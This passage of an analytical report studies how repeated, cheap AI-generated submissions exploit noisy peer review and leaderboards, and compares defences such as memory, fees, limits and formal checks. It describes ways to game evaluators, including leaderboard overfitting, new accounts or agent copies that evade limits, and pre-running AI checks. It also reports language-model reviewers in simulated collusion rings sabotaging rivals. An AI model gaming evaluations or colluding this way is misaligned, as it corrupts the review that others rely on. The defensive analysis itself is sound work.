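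The table compares these designs with two others. "Very good work" means work better than 98% of submissions (q = 2). The three-committee design uses a bar that still accepts 22.7% of all work on a single attempt.

| Design | Median work, one attempt | Median work, ten attempts | 25th percentile, ten attempts | Very good work, one attempt | Committee reviews per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
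| One committee | 13% | 75% | 26% | 87% | 1 |
| Average of three committees | 5% | 40% | 1.5% | 99% | 3 |
| Second committee must confirm | 1.7% | 16% | 0.9% | 76% | about 1.2 |
| Higher bar | 1.4% | 13% | 1.5% | 52% | 1 |
| Average of all scores so far | 13% | 16% | 3% | 87% | 1 |

### Larger panels

Averaging the scores of m independent committees divides the variance of the noise by m. The agreement between two such panels is then

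r / (r + (1 − r)/m)

This is 0.56 for one committee and 0.79 for three. A paper at the 90th percentile now passes 81% of the time on a single attempt instead of 62%.

If everyone tried up to ten times and each attempt went to three committees, 7% of below-median work would get in, compared with 30% under one committee. The share of above-median work that gets in would fall from 95% to 88%. The average paper would take nearly 20 committee reviews instead of nearly six, because each attempt uses three committees and papers need more attempts.

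A design that needs less reviewing sends work to a second committee only if the first has accepted it, and requires both to approve. This adds about a quarter to the reviewing and cuts the chance that median work is accepted within ten attempts to 16%. But good work also has to pass twice. At NeurIPS 2021, the rule would have accepted 99 of the 882 duplicated papers instead of about 200.

Extra committees don't help with persistent errors that all reviewers share.

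### Why more reviews may not help a conference

Zhang and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that in their model, asking for more than three reviews per paper rarely gives a conference a better result. They count all the reviews a paper receives over its lifetime, including those after resubmission, and look for the policy that achieves a given quality with the fewest reviews. In their main examples, the best number of reviews per round was one or two.

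Both results can be true because they assume different behaviour. The ten-attempt odds describe a generator that tries ten times whatever its chances. In the simplest version of Zhang and colleagues' model, a conference offsets the resubmission gap by setting its acceptance threshold high enough to deter well-informed authors from submitting weak papers. Extra reviews mainly help good papers get accepted sooner, which rarely saves enough rounds to make up for the added reviewing.

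That deterrence fails when attempts are quick and almost free, so the ten-attempt odds are the better guide for an AI system. The result doesn't always hold for human authors either. Zhang and colleagues found that more reviews per paper improve quality when a conference allows only a few submissions of each paper. Their model also leaves out fatal flaws that only one sharp reviewer would notice.

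A single review works badly when authors are unsure how good their papers are. In simulations of up to ten rounds, conferences using one review per round reached less than 40% of the quality of those using two, because authors learned too slowly which papers to give up on.

More accurate reviews helped much more than extra ones. In one version of the model, half of all papers are good and each submission gets three reviews. A paper needs almost 6.7 reviews on average over its lifetime when each reviewer is right 60% of the time, and 3.4 when each is right 70% of the time. With perfect reviewers the average reaches its minimum of 1.5, because nobody submits the bad papers and the good ones need only one round.

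Less noisy reviewing would also help against a generator that never stops submitting. In the NeurIPS model, halving the variance of each reviewer's noise has the same effect as doubling the panel. It would raise the agreement between individual reviewers from about 0.3 to 0.46. This would take no extra reviewers, though each might have to spend longer on a paper.

### Letting earlier scores count

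Evaluator memory is a rule under which earlier verdicts on the same work count in later ones. Suppose the evaluator accepts work only when the average of all its scores so far clears the usual bar. After k reviews, the average score of median work is above the bar with probability

Φ(−1.128√k)

This probability is 13% after one review, 5.5% after two, 2.5% after three and 0.02% after ten. The sum over all k is about 23%, which is an upper bound on the chance that median work ever passes. The actual chance is about 16%, because the sum counts some lucky papers more than once. Nearly all of that 16% comes from the first three attempts.

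If earlier scores are not kept, enough attempts will eventually get any work accepted. When they are kept and averaged with the new ones, work at the 25th percentile has only a 3% chance of ever being accepted, however often it is resubmitted, and work at the 75th percentile has a 58% chance. Everything above the 84th percentile is still accepted eventually, because its average score settles above the acceptance threshold.

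Good papers that are unlucky in their first review have to wait longer. A paper at the 90th percentile that fails its first review has a 38% chance of passing the second, compared with 62% if the second committee ignored the earlier score.

Counting old scores disadvantages people who improve their work even more. Suppose a median paper fails, and its authors then revise it until it reaches the 84th percentile. It would have a 50% chance with a new committee but only a 14% chance under the averaging rule, because the average includes the unrevised version's score. Giving old scores less weight after a major revision would help, but someone would have to check that the revision was real.

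### Recognising the same work again

Memory works only if the evaluator can match a new attempt with earlier ones. If a generator submits ten variants and the evaluator treats each one as new, the chance that at least one passes goes back to 75%. Exact copies are easy to match, but a paper with a new title, a different structure and rewritten text may not be.

An evaluator could attach the record to the task instead. All attempts to fix the same software bug would then share one history, regardless of who wrote them or how different they looked. But a correct fix would inherit the bad scores of the failed attempts before it. Research papers would be even harder to handle this way, because two groups may legitimately work on the same question, and a loose matching rule would penalise one group for the other's failures.

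Zhang and colleagues simulated a conference with memory, where a resubmitted paper's earlier reviews count as extra reviews, for up to five submissions. Papers in the simulation are either good or bad, and authors and reviewers each judge them correctly 75% of the time. Memory reduced the number of reviews the conference needed but only slightly raised the best quality it could reach. Zhang and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and think the idea is "unlikely to be a game changer".

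Memory seems to help less in that simulation than in the NeurIPS calculation, again because the simulated authors give up when a paper isn't worth resubmitting. Against a generator that never gives up, memory provides much of the protection that the authors' own judgement provides in the simulation.

Their simulation also suggests being strict in the first two rounds and more lenient afterwards. Papers that come back after several rejections tend to be good, because their authors have strong private reasons to believe in them. That policy would be dangerous with AI-generated work. When another attempt takes almost no effort or money, persistence is weak evidence of quality, and leniency in later rounds would reward generators for making more attempts.

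### Raising the bar

An evaluator that can't recognise repeated attempts can still raise the bar for every attempt. NeurIPS would have to raise its bar from 0.748 to about 1.46 to hold median work to a 13% chance over ten attempts. Median work would then have a 1.4% chance on each attempt. However, very good work would pass on its first attempt 52% of the time instead of 87%, and the conference would accept about 7% of submissions.

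This is close to the Bonferroni correction in statistics, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. A scientist who runs ten tests and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm allows each test a 0.5% chance. Here, dividing 13% by ten gives 1.3% per attempt and a bar of 1.48. The correction is slightly too strict because it adds up the chances as if no two attempts could both succeed.

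The bar has to rise with the number of attempts, but only gradually. To keep the chance that median work passes at least once at 13%, the bar must be about 1.98 for a hundred attempts and 2.41 for a thousand. Very good work would then have a 23% chance of passing on each attempt at the lower bar and an 8% chance at the higher one.

The evaluator also has to guess how many attempts a generator will make. Someone who submits once faces the same bar as a system that submits a thousand times, so other people's repeated attempts make acceptance harder for occasional submitters. Where reviewers are available, requiring a second committee to confirm acceptances is a better option. Median work then has almost the same chance of acceptance over ten attempts, while very good work keeps a 76% chance per attempt.

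### What prediction competitions learned

Machine learning competitions have dealt with repeated entries for years. Entrants predict the answers to a set of test questions, see their score on a public leaderboard, and try again. The same predictions always get the same score, so resubmitting adds no new noise. But entrants can gradually fit their predictions to the quirks of that test set, and their scores then overstate how well they would do on new questions.

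If entrants chose all their entries in advance, the damage would be small. Suppose there are N test questions and n entries. The chance that any entry's score is wrong by more than ε is then at most

2n · exp(−2ε²N)

Like the Bonferroni correction, this adds up the chance of error over all the entries. With 10,000 questions and ten entries, we can be 95% sure that every score is within 1.7 percentage points of the truth. With a thousand entries, the margin grows to 2.3 points.

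The guarantee no longer holds when people choose each entry after seeing earlier scores. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, demonstrates this with 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Combining random guesses according to their scores raised an entrant's leaderboard score from 50% to 80% within a thousand submissions, although the entries had no predictive power.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simple defence in which the leaderboard updates an entrant's score only if a new entry beats that entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the old score again, so the entrant learns nothing from small changes caused by chance.

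In the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of entries, while the Ladder's error grows no faster than the cube root of the logarithm of that number, however entrants choose their entries. The rule also made little difference to honest entrants. On real entries from a competition run by the company Kaggle, the Ladder's leaderboard showed no statistically significant differences from the original.

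*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes a later randomised version that reduces the error bound further. The bound shrinks as 1/N^0.4 instead of 1/N^(1/3). Ignoring constants, it falls from about 4.6 to 2.5 percentage points with N = 10,000 questions.

The Ladder has the same weakness as evaluator memory. Its usual form keeps one record per entrant and relies on each entrant having only one account. Zheng shows that the error bound grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so eight accounts double it. An entrant who opens a new account for every submission learns at least as much as on an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt suggest a more cautious version that keeps a record for each rank on the leaderboard instead of each entrant, so there is no need to know who is behind an account.

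For human review, the equivalent would be to tell submitters only whether a new attempt was clearly better than the last one, not how close it came. That would make it harder for a generator to learn what reviewers tend to miss, but it would also hide feedback that honest authors need in order to improve. It wouldn't prevent lucky acceptances, because a new panel can give the same work a much higher score by chance.

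### Majorities of AI judges

Adding AI judges is much cheaper than adding committees, but a majority vote can make matters worse. Iyengar gives the exact condition. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true and false acceptance rates of one judge, and Tₖ and Fₖ those of a majority of k judges. With many attempts, the majority has lower precision than a single judge if

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

The vote does harm when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. A rise in false acceptances alone doesn't make the vote harmful, because true acceptances may rise by a larger factor.

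Majority voting makes the verdict that most judges favour more likely to prevail. A wrong answer that fools a quarter of judges has a 25% chance of passing one judge chosen at random, but only a 5% chance of passing a majority vote of nine. For a wrong answer that fools three quarters of judges, the chance rises from 75% to 95%. A third of wrong MATH-500 answers fooled at least six of eight judges, which puts them in this second group.

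Iyengar compared one judge with a majority vote of nine, choosing the judges at random from those eight. On MATH-500, the majority vote raised the chance of accepting a wrong answer from 50.7% to 53.4% (a factor of 1.05) and the chance of accepting a correct answer from 93.1% to 95.5% (a factor of 1.03). It lowered precision on 61% of problems, but average precision hardly changed, so the extra judges made little difference overall.

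On GPQA, the set of hard science questions, majority voting helped. The chance of accepting a wrong answer fell by a quarter, and the chance of accepting a correct one rose by 7%. Precision improved on 86% of questions, and average precision rose from 57% to 64%. With 64 candidate answers per question, using nine judges raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

Even there, always using nine judges worked poorly when each judgement used as much of the budget as producing another answer. It did 3.8 points worse on average than the best choice for each budget, while always using one judge did 2.6 points worse. Evaluators would have to test their own judges on answers they already know to be right or wrong before deciding how many to use.

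A majority vote mainly reduces the chance that a wrong answer passes by luck when it is submitted repeatedly. A wrong answer that fools a quarter of judges has a 94% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts if a new judge decides each time. If a majority of nine new judges decides each time, the chance falls to 39%. The vote does not protect against answers that fool most judges.

### Checklists that direct reviewers' attention

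Liu and colleagues tested whether a shared checklist could reduce the noise caused by reviewers noticing different issues. They estimate that a single reviewer raises only about 6% of the issues that further reviewers would eventually find.

The checklist comes from claims in past reviews that someone could settle by looking at the paper. Similar claims were grouped into general questions, such as whether a paper makes adequate comparisons with earlier methods.

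The main choice was how general to make the questions. Very specific questions rarely apply to another paper, and very broad ones apply to almost every paper. Liu and colleagues chose the level of generality at which two reviews of the same paper overlapped most, after subtracting the overlap between reviews of different papers. For both NeurIPS 2021 and ICLR 2022, the best of the levels they tried had 100 questions.

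A shared checklist can also introduce error of its own. If it leaves out something important, every reviewer may give that issue too little weight. The total error is therefore

error = variance + bias²

where the bias is how far the checklist shifts the average score from what a very large group of unaided reviewers would give.

Liu and colleagues tested committees of simulated AI reviewers, with and without a checklist, on 30 papers each from NeurIPS and ICLR. The checklist cut the error of a three-member committee by 58% for NeurIPS and 21% for ICLR. Averaging also removes noise, so committees without the checklist matched that accuracy once they had about ten members for NeurIPS or five for ICLR.

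The reported NeurIPS figures imply that the checklist cut the random error that differs from one three-person committee to the next by about four fifths. More than half of the remaining error was bias, which every committee using the checklist would share. Resubmitting the same paper would therefore gain much less than it would without the checklist, but a generator that learned what the checklist leaves out could benefit on every submission.

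The simulation probably overstates the checklist's benefit, because Liu and colleagues designed the unaided reviewers to concentrate on a narrow set of issues, which is the problem a checklist addresses. The official NeurIPS checklist also did almost as well as the new one. For a committee of four, the error was 0.14 with the NeurIPS checklist, 0.10 with the new one and 0.21 with no checklist.

A small study with people supports the same conclusion. Twenty participants ranked two sets of three NeurIPS papers, one set with a checklist that an AI had filled in and one without. They put 48% of pairs in the wrong order without the checklist, which is close to guessing, and 22% with it. The order counted as correct came from NeurIPS 2021, so the study shows that the checklist moved people towards the conference's verdict, but not that the verdict was right.

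### Checks that submitters can run too

A checklist or screening tool becomes less informative once submitters can use it themselves. In *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, Fourie models a journal whose experts can read only a quarter of its submissions. The journal can reject the rest unread or give them to an AI tool. In the main example, the tool passes 75% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. Readers see whether the journal approved a paper, but not whether an expert or the tool checked it.

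Authors can run the same tool before submitting and pay to fix whatever it would flag. In the model, these repairs change the tool's verdict but not the quality an expert would see. If repairs are cheap enough, everyone makes them and the tool passes every paper. When one paper in five is good, the journal's precision then falls from 58% to 25%. If the journal rejected every paper that no expert had read, its precision would be 100%, because the model assumes that experts make no mistakes, but most good papers would be rejected without a review.

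If some authors with flagged papers pay for repairs and others don't, the expected benefit of repairs must equal their cost. Repairs help only if the paper goes to the tool, which happens to three quarters of papers. So if repairs cost $300 and the journal charges no fee, approval is worth $300 / 0.75 = $400. The tool's accuracy in earlier trials doesn't affect that figure.

More gaming doesn't always make approval less valuable. Fourie measures the value of approval as the gap in average quality between approved and unapproved papers. When 60% of papers are good, that gap grows from 0.64 to 0.67 once everyone can pass the tool, because the tool no longer rejects good papers by mistake. But the share of approved papers that are good falls from 89% to 67%.

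The assumption that good and bad papers take equal effort to repair also matters, because if good papers were easier to repair, passing the tool would still be some evidence of quality. The assumption that experts can't be fooled is optimistic, since presentation influences people who judge AI output.

Such tools are already in use. In August 2026, Refine, an AI referee built by economists, announced partnerships with two leading economics publishers. The economist Luis Garicano predicted that authors would run it on their papers before submitting them, so it would "find nothing new" when the journal ran it. If a journal uses the tool only for a technical check after experts have accepted a paper, the check can't let in work that they would have rejected.

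Authors may also fix real mistakes when they run a check in advance. Whether running it in advance undermines the check depends on what it takes to pass. A formal proof checker is just as reliable when authors use it first. It is much easier to pass a check for missing sections or unclear wording without improving the research.

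## Designs that limit attempts or make the submitter prove more

A limit on submissions protects an evaluator only if it is low. In the model fitted to NeurIPS 2021, someone whose papers are all at the 25th percentile has a 45% chance of at least one acceptance under a limit of 20 papers, 14% under a limit of five and 6% under a limit of two. If each submission instead carries a fee of more than about 3% of what acceptance is worth, that person has no reason to submit.

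### The limits that venues have set

The table shows the odds under some actual limits. It assumes every venue has the same bar as NeurIPS and uses a new panel for each attempt, so it compares the limits rather than forecasting results.

| Rule | Attempts allowed | 25th-percentile work | Median work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027, papers with no qualified reviewer among the authors | 1 | 3% | 13% |
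| arXiv, from October 2026 | 2 a month | 6% | 24% |
| STOC 2027 | 5 | 14% | 50% |
| NIH, the main US funder of medical research | 6 a year | 16% | 57% |
| ICLR 2027, all authors | 20 | 45% | 94% |

ICLR's organisers set a limit of 20 papers per author, though they find it hard to imagine how one author could contribute meaningfully to that many. They set the limit high to protect junior researchers in large groups, who can't always control which papers their supervisor joins as a co-author. No author had more than 20 papers accepted in 2026.

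If an author is still over the limit when full papers are due, ICLR rejects the excess papers at random. This gives authors a strong reason to choose which papers to keep before then. On Lawford's scale, where manuscript values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best 20 of 40 papers average 0.74, while a random 20 average 0.5.

STOC set its submission limit because its committee of 99 couldn't discuss papers properly if it received too many. It also expected an increase in mediocre papers from authors who don't know the field's standards and so don't hold back weak work.

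NIH (2025) says that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. The agency's limit of six applications a year includes resubmissions, so it also restricts second attempts at the same idea. Few investigators had been submitting more than that.

arXiv's moderators used to slow down only people who submitted far more than one person could plausibly write. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that AI has made that threshold unclear, and calls the new limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. A submitter can also have only three papers in the queue at once. A rejected paper still counts towards the month's two, because it has already taken up a moderator's time, as 闻乐 (2026) reports for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

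### What has happened since

Submission totals have kept rising under all four sets of limits. ICLR's submissions roughly tripled. The STOC committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without new policies. STOC's public list reached 1,665.

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026. In October, the first month under the new limit, it received a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. At the pace of the previous two years, the monthly total would have risen by about 3%. One month is too little to show whether the limit slowed growth.

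A limit can also help without changing the total number of submissions much. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. If so, a limit should be judged by how much it reduces moderators' workload.

NIH reviewed a record 33,640 applications for its May 2026 funding round and had more than 35,000 under review for January 2027, not counting small business grants. A lapse in government funding had delayed many review meetings, so the record isn't clear evidence that the limit failed. *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) says that because of this volume, most meetings will discuss 30–35% of applications instead of about half. The loss of discussion may matter less than it seems, since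 discussion did little to increase agreement between the NeurIPS committees.

### Why limits depend on scarce identities

Ten accounts with two attempts each provide 20 attempts, which brings the odds for 25th-percentile work back to 45%. A limit therefore works only if new identities are hard to get. ICLR requires every author to have a profile on its submission site, and new profiles without an institutional email address can take two weeks to approve. Since January 2026, new arXiv authors have needed an endorsement from an established author.

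People can also get around per-person limits through their co-authors. arXiv counts a paper only against the person who submits it, so the astronomy blog telescoper (2026) predicts that large collaborations will take turns submitting. At ICLR, adding one qualified co-author to a newcomer's papers raises the newcomer's limit from one paper to 20. The organisers admit that this gives qualified researchers a reason to offer "gift authorships" on work they had no part in, and say they are watching for it. The limit of 20 is partly meant to stop one person from doing this on a very large scale.

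If a company limits each AI agent to two attempts, starting another copy of the agent would get around the limit. A limit per task, or per person responsible for the agent, would be harder to evade.

A venue's limit also doesn't stop someone from submitting the work elsewhere. If three conferences a year each allowed 20 papers, someone with 25th-percentile work could submit 60 times and have an 83% chance of at least one acceptance.

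### What limits cost honest authors

A limit of five submissions reduces a strong researcher's expected acceptances far more than a weak one's. Someone with ten papers at the 90th percentile can expect 6.2 acceptances without the limit and 3.1 with it, while someone with ten at the 25th percentile loses about 0.15 of an acceptance. Limits are therefore worthwhile only if the people they stop tend to have weaker work, or if the reviewing they save is valuable enough. ICLR's data give some support for the first condition, since many of its most prolific authors had low acceptance rates.

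ICLR's organisers acknowledge that the newcomer limit could hurt established researchers from other fields, whose publications are in venues that don't count towards qualification.

Rules from different venues can also combine in ways nobody planned. STOC requires authors to post each paper on arXiv before its 2 November deadline. An author who started posting after arXiv's limit took effect on 1 October could post only four papers in time, two in October and two in November. To post a fifth, the author would need an exception or a co-author to post it.

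### Paying with reviews

ICLR requires anyone who submits three or more papers to review at least six, and may reject their own papers if they don't finish. ICML requires anyone who submits four or more papers to review or help organise the conference, and may reject all the papers of a reviewer who neglects the job.

These duties bring in reviewers, but submitting an extra paper adds almost no reviewing work. A qualified researcher who submits 20 papers as sole author owes ICLR six reviews, the same as someone who submits three. At three reviews per paper, those 20 papers need 60 reviews. Requiring three reviews for every paper submitted would cover the load and add several hours of work to each attempt. But hurried or resentful reviewers might add noise, and a submitter who generates papers with AI could have AI write the reviews too.

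### Fees

An author gains by submitting if the chance of acceptance exceeds c/v, the cost of an attempt divided by the value of acceptance. In the fitted model, a fee above about 3% of that value deters authors from submitting 25th-percentile work, and a fee above about 13% deters them from submitting median work. If acceptance is worth $2,000, those thresholds are about $60 and $260.

Charging a fee for every attempt has two advantages over limiting the number of attempts. The evaluator doesn't need to know who is submitting, because opening a second account doesn't avoid the fee. The evaluator also doesn't have to guess how persistent a generator will be, because if submitting a piece of work once isn't worth the fee, submitting it a hundred times isn't either.

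Tang and colleagues note that some computer science venues have introduced submission fees. One of them, the general AI conference IJCAI-ECAI 2026, set a fee of $100 per paper but waived it if none of the authors had another paper there, so an author with two papers pays for both. The conference said it would spend the proceeds on supporting reviewers. There doesn't appear to be a published estimate of how the fee changed what people submitted.

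In the model, a $100 fee deters median work only if acceptance is worth less than about $770, and 25th-percentile work only if acceptance is worth less than about $3,400. A paper at a major conference can help someone get a well-paid job, so $100 may deter very little. Waiving the fee for people who submit only one paper helps newcomers, but it brings back the need to check identities.

The larger objection to fees is that they are unfair, since a fee a company would barely notice could stop a student in a poor country from submitting excellent work. Waivers help, but the venue then has to decide who deserves one.

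Refunding the fee when work is accepted reduces what good authors pay and deters bad authors almost as well. If an author has probability p of acceptance and values acceptance at v, they submit with a refundable fee f when p is greater than f/(v + f). Deterring median work then requires a fee of 15% of the value of acceptance, compared with 13% without refunds. An author at the 90th percentile who keeps trying until accepted would pay 9% of that value on average, compared with 21% without refunds. However, if the venue kept the fees from rejected papers, refunds would give it a reason to reject them.

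The embarrassment of a rejection works like a submission fee that is refunded if the paper is accepted. ICLR adds to that embarrassment by naming every paper's authors after review, even if the paper was rejected.

A company could similarly charge its own reviewers' time to the budget of the team that runs the AI agent.

### A voluntary lottery before review

Tang and colleagues study whether authors would accept a small risk of random rejection so that reviewers have less to read. In their model, an author can enter a lottery that rejects the paper unread with probability L. The venue accepts a fixed share of submissions, so the lottery doesn't change how many papers get published. It improves the selection of papers only if reviewers become more accurate when they have fewer to read.

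The model assumes that noise depends on the share w of papers that reach reviewers:

noise = σ × w^β

Here σ is the noise when reviewers read everything, and β is how strongly noise responds to the workload. The main examples use L = 10% and β = 8. If everyone enters, 90% of papers remain and the noise falls by 57%, since 0.9^8 is 0.43. If β were 1, the noise would fall by only 10%.

Ideally, all papers above some level of quality would enter review and all those below it would stay out. Weak papers use reviewers' time and have little chance of acceptance, so losing some of them does little harm.

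Tang and colleagues prove that voluntary participation follows the same pattern, but with a lower cutoff. Weak authors give up little by entering the lottery, and they gain if they care about the quality of what they read. The lottery achieves more than 80% of its possible benefit when authors give 90% of the weight to the quality of the literature, but almost none when they give almost all the weight to their own publications.

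The size of the benefit depends on β, and 8 looks far too high. It implies that doubling the workload would multiply noise by 256. In the ICLR scores, a doubling of submissions coincided with about 4% more noise, which implies a β of about 0.06. At that value, a 10% lottery would reduce noise by 0.6%. The ICLR figure may understate the effect of workload because the conference also recruited more reviewers as it grew, but 0.06 is still very far from 8.

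The authors offer the lottery as a thought experiment, not as a policy recommendation. It is also a weak defense against repeated submission. A generator that optimizes only for its own acceptances would never enter voluntarily. Even a compulsory 10% lottery would lower the chance of success for 20 attempts at the 25th percentile only from 45% to 42%, if noise stayed the same, and the generator could make up the difference with two or three more attempts.

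### Asking authors to rank their own papers

Authors usually know something about which of their papers is best. In *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021), the statistician Weijie Su proposed using that knowledge to correct reviewers' scores. Each author ranks their papers, and the conference then adjusts the scores to be consistent with the ranking, keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible.

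Suppose an author ranks paper A above paper B. If reviewers give A a 7 and B a 5, the scores stay the same. If they give A a 5 and B a 7, both papers get a 6. This adjustment lowers a lucky score unless the author had independently ranked that paper near the top.

The correction could protect strongly against repeated submission. It makes an author's highest score equal to the highest running average of the scores, taken from the top of the author's ranking down. This is the same calculation as averaging all the scores a piece of work has received so far. If an author submits ten median papers and ranks them at random because they are equally good, the chance of at least one acceptance falls from 75% to 16%. For ten papers at the 25th percentile, it falls from 26% to 3%.

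Su proved that authors do best by ranking their papers honestly if each extra point in a paper's corrected score is worth at least as much to them as the one before. Acceptance doesn't meet this condition, because points above the bar add nothing. Suppose the bar is 6 and an author expects paper A to get a 7 and paper B a 5. An honest ranking gets only A accepted, but ranking B first changes both scores to 6 and gets both accepted. Conferences could reduce this temptation by using the rankings only to decide which papers need another look.

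ICML tested the idea in 2023, when 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 submissions. Su and colleagues found that the corrected scores were better estimates of what reviewers would say on average than the original scores. A follow-up found that the papers authors ranked highest later received about twice as many citations as the ones they ranked lowest. This is good evidence that authors know something reviewers miss. However, the rankings didn't affect decisions, so authors had no reason to lie.

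The method also requires knowing which papers share an author, so a generator that uses a new account for each attempt would escape it. Someone who ranks papers by what reviewers tend to like would reinforce reviewers' persistent errors.

### Disclosing how many versions someone tried

An evaluator that knows how many attempts each person makes can raise the bar for only those who make many. For someone who makes ten, the Bonferroni correction from the previous section sets the bar at 1.48, which gives median work a 1.3% chance of passing on each attempt. Anyone who submits once would keep the ordinary bar, which gives median work a 13% chance.

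Honest disclosure would therefore lower a median author's chance of acceptance by almost 12 percentage points per attempt. If the venue audits 5% of submissions and catches every false report among them, removing the incentive to lie requires a penalty that hurts the author more than 2.3 times as much as acceptance would help. A year's ban might be enough to deter a researcher, but not someone using a disposable account.

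The meaning of the number of attempts also depends on what counts as an attempt. Nine earlier rejections are evidence against a paper, but nine discarded drafts may only mean that the author worked hard on the tenth. Discarded drafts are more worrying if the author used an AI reviewer to choose among them.

ICLR and STOC require authors to disclose how they used AI, which is different from disclosing how many versions they produced. Disclosing the number of attempts should be easiest inside an organisation that runs its own AI agents, because it can log every attempt instead of relying on the submitter's word.

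### Machine-checked proofs

An author can have a computer check a proof by writing the theorem and the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program then verifies that each step follows from the rules, so extra attempts don't weaken the check. About 45% of OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts came with such code.

People still have to decide whether the formal theorem expresses what the author claims. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0. A statement that looks right can therefore mean something slightly different and be easy to prove. Missing that difference would be a persistent error, and a generator that could choose its own wording might find it by making many attempts.

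The remedy is for people to write or approve the formal statement before the attempts begin, so they make one judgement per problem, however many proofs the generator tries. This works less well when the generator chooses its own problems, because every new theorem needs a new judgement.

Machine checking doesn't show that a theorem matters either. ICLR's organisers divide reviewing into correctness, which they call mostly objective though sometimes very laborious to check, and significance, which they call entirely subjective. If machines check correctness, people still have to judge significance, and they may be less consistent about it, as the 2014 NeurIPS committees were about potential impact. A generator could still get true but dull theorems published by submitting repeatedly, though these do less harm than false ones.

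The drawback is that writing the formal version takes effort, though AI increasingly does this work. The method can also cover software whose requirements people can state exactly, but it can't show that an experiment happened or that a policy proposal is wise.

### Making authors explain their work

STOC requires a 20- to 30-minute video for each paper. At least one listed author must appear in it and give the talk, although AI may help with the slides. The author has to explain why the problem matters, how the proof works and what made it difficult. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

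The video requirement means each attempt takes human time again, mostly the submitter's. Someone who spent months on a proof can explain it with little preparation, while someone who got it from an AI system has to learn it first. This difference makes the video more informative than the kind of check Fourie's model covers, which good and bad papers can pass with equal effort.

Reviewers don't have to watch the videos. If all 1,665 papers had a 25-minute video, the total would be almost 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. The committee suggests using them mainly when reviewers suspect that the authors don't understand their own work.

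A talk can also mislead, because an author can understand a proof that contains a mistake or memorize a script written by AI. STOC allows reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, which could add noise or disadvantage people who are nervous or speaking a foreign language. Live questions, like those the TMLR editor asked authors, would be harder to prepare for but would take reviewers' time.

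STOC will announce its decisions in February 2027, so there are no results yet. Submissions doubled even though authors knew about the video in advance.

### When access rules reward unfair reviews

Rules that link submitting with reviewing can give reviewers a reason to cheat. Li and colleagues simulated conferences whose reviewers were also authors competing for places. Reviewers could sabotage a rival by scoring a paper two levels too low, or collude by giving an ally the top score. Conferences audited 1% of dishonest reviews and barred the reviewers responsible for two rounds.

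A single act of sabotage gains little, because the freed place goes to an otherwise rejected paper that the saboteur can't choose. If 100 papers are equally likely to get the place and two belong to the saboteur, the expected gain is 0.02 acceptances. For a ring of five people with two papers each, the expected gain is 0.1 acceptances at the same risk.

When everyone could submit three papers per round, self-interested reviewers sabotaged 10% of the time and the total value of accepted papers fell by 1.5%. When an author's limit instead rose with their past scores, a low score also hurt a rival in later rounds. Under that rule, self-interested reviewers sabotaged 61% of the time and the total value fell by 13.5%.

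A rule like ICLR's, which lets only people with accepted papers review, favoured established authors. Their acceptance rate was 0.9 percentage points higher than newcomers' when reviewing was honest, and 2.7 points higher when there was sabotage and collusion.

The success of collusion depended mainly on who chose the reviewers. With 10,000 reviewers assigned at random, a ring of 20 got only 0.24% of its papers accepted through collusion. When the conference granted 30% of members' requests to review one another's papers, the ring got 71% accepted this way. Venues that limit submissions can avoid much of the danger by assigning reviewers mostly at random and keeping limits independent of past scores.

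These results describe what self-interested agents would do, and nobody has measured how many real reviewers behave that way. Li and colleagues also gave the choices to language models, and those in a ring sabotaged outsiders much more often than other reviewers did, even when told to count only their own papers. This is a reason to be cautious about letting AI systems judge work that competes with their own.

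### The designs compared

| Design | What it blocks | What it costs | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on submissions | Many attempts by one identity at one venue | Good papers by prolific authors; identity checks | Moderate for the arithmetic; weak in practice, since totals kept rising |
| Reviewing duties | Little, unless they grow with every paper | Authors' time; possibly careless reviews | Weak; several venues use them, with no measured effect on attempts |
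| Fee for every attempt | Work with a low chance of acceptance, whoever submits it | Unfair to poorer authors without waivers | Moderate in theory; no clear result from a conference |
| Voluntary lottery | Some weak papers from public-spirited authors | Random loss of papers | Weak; the benefit needs noise to rise steeply with workload |
| Authors' own rankings | Lucky scores among one author's papers | Honest rankings; matching papers to authors | Moderate; a large trial at ICML, but with nothing at stake |
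| Disclosure of attempts | Hidden repetition, if someone can verify the count | Audits or access to logs | Weak; follows from theory, with no trial |
| Machine-checked proof | False proofs, however many attempts | Formal proofs; people must still judge the statement and its importance | Strong for correctness, in mathematics and some software |
| Explanatory video | Work its authors don't understand | Hours per paper for authors; some unfair rejections | Weak so far; STOC's first results come in 2027 |
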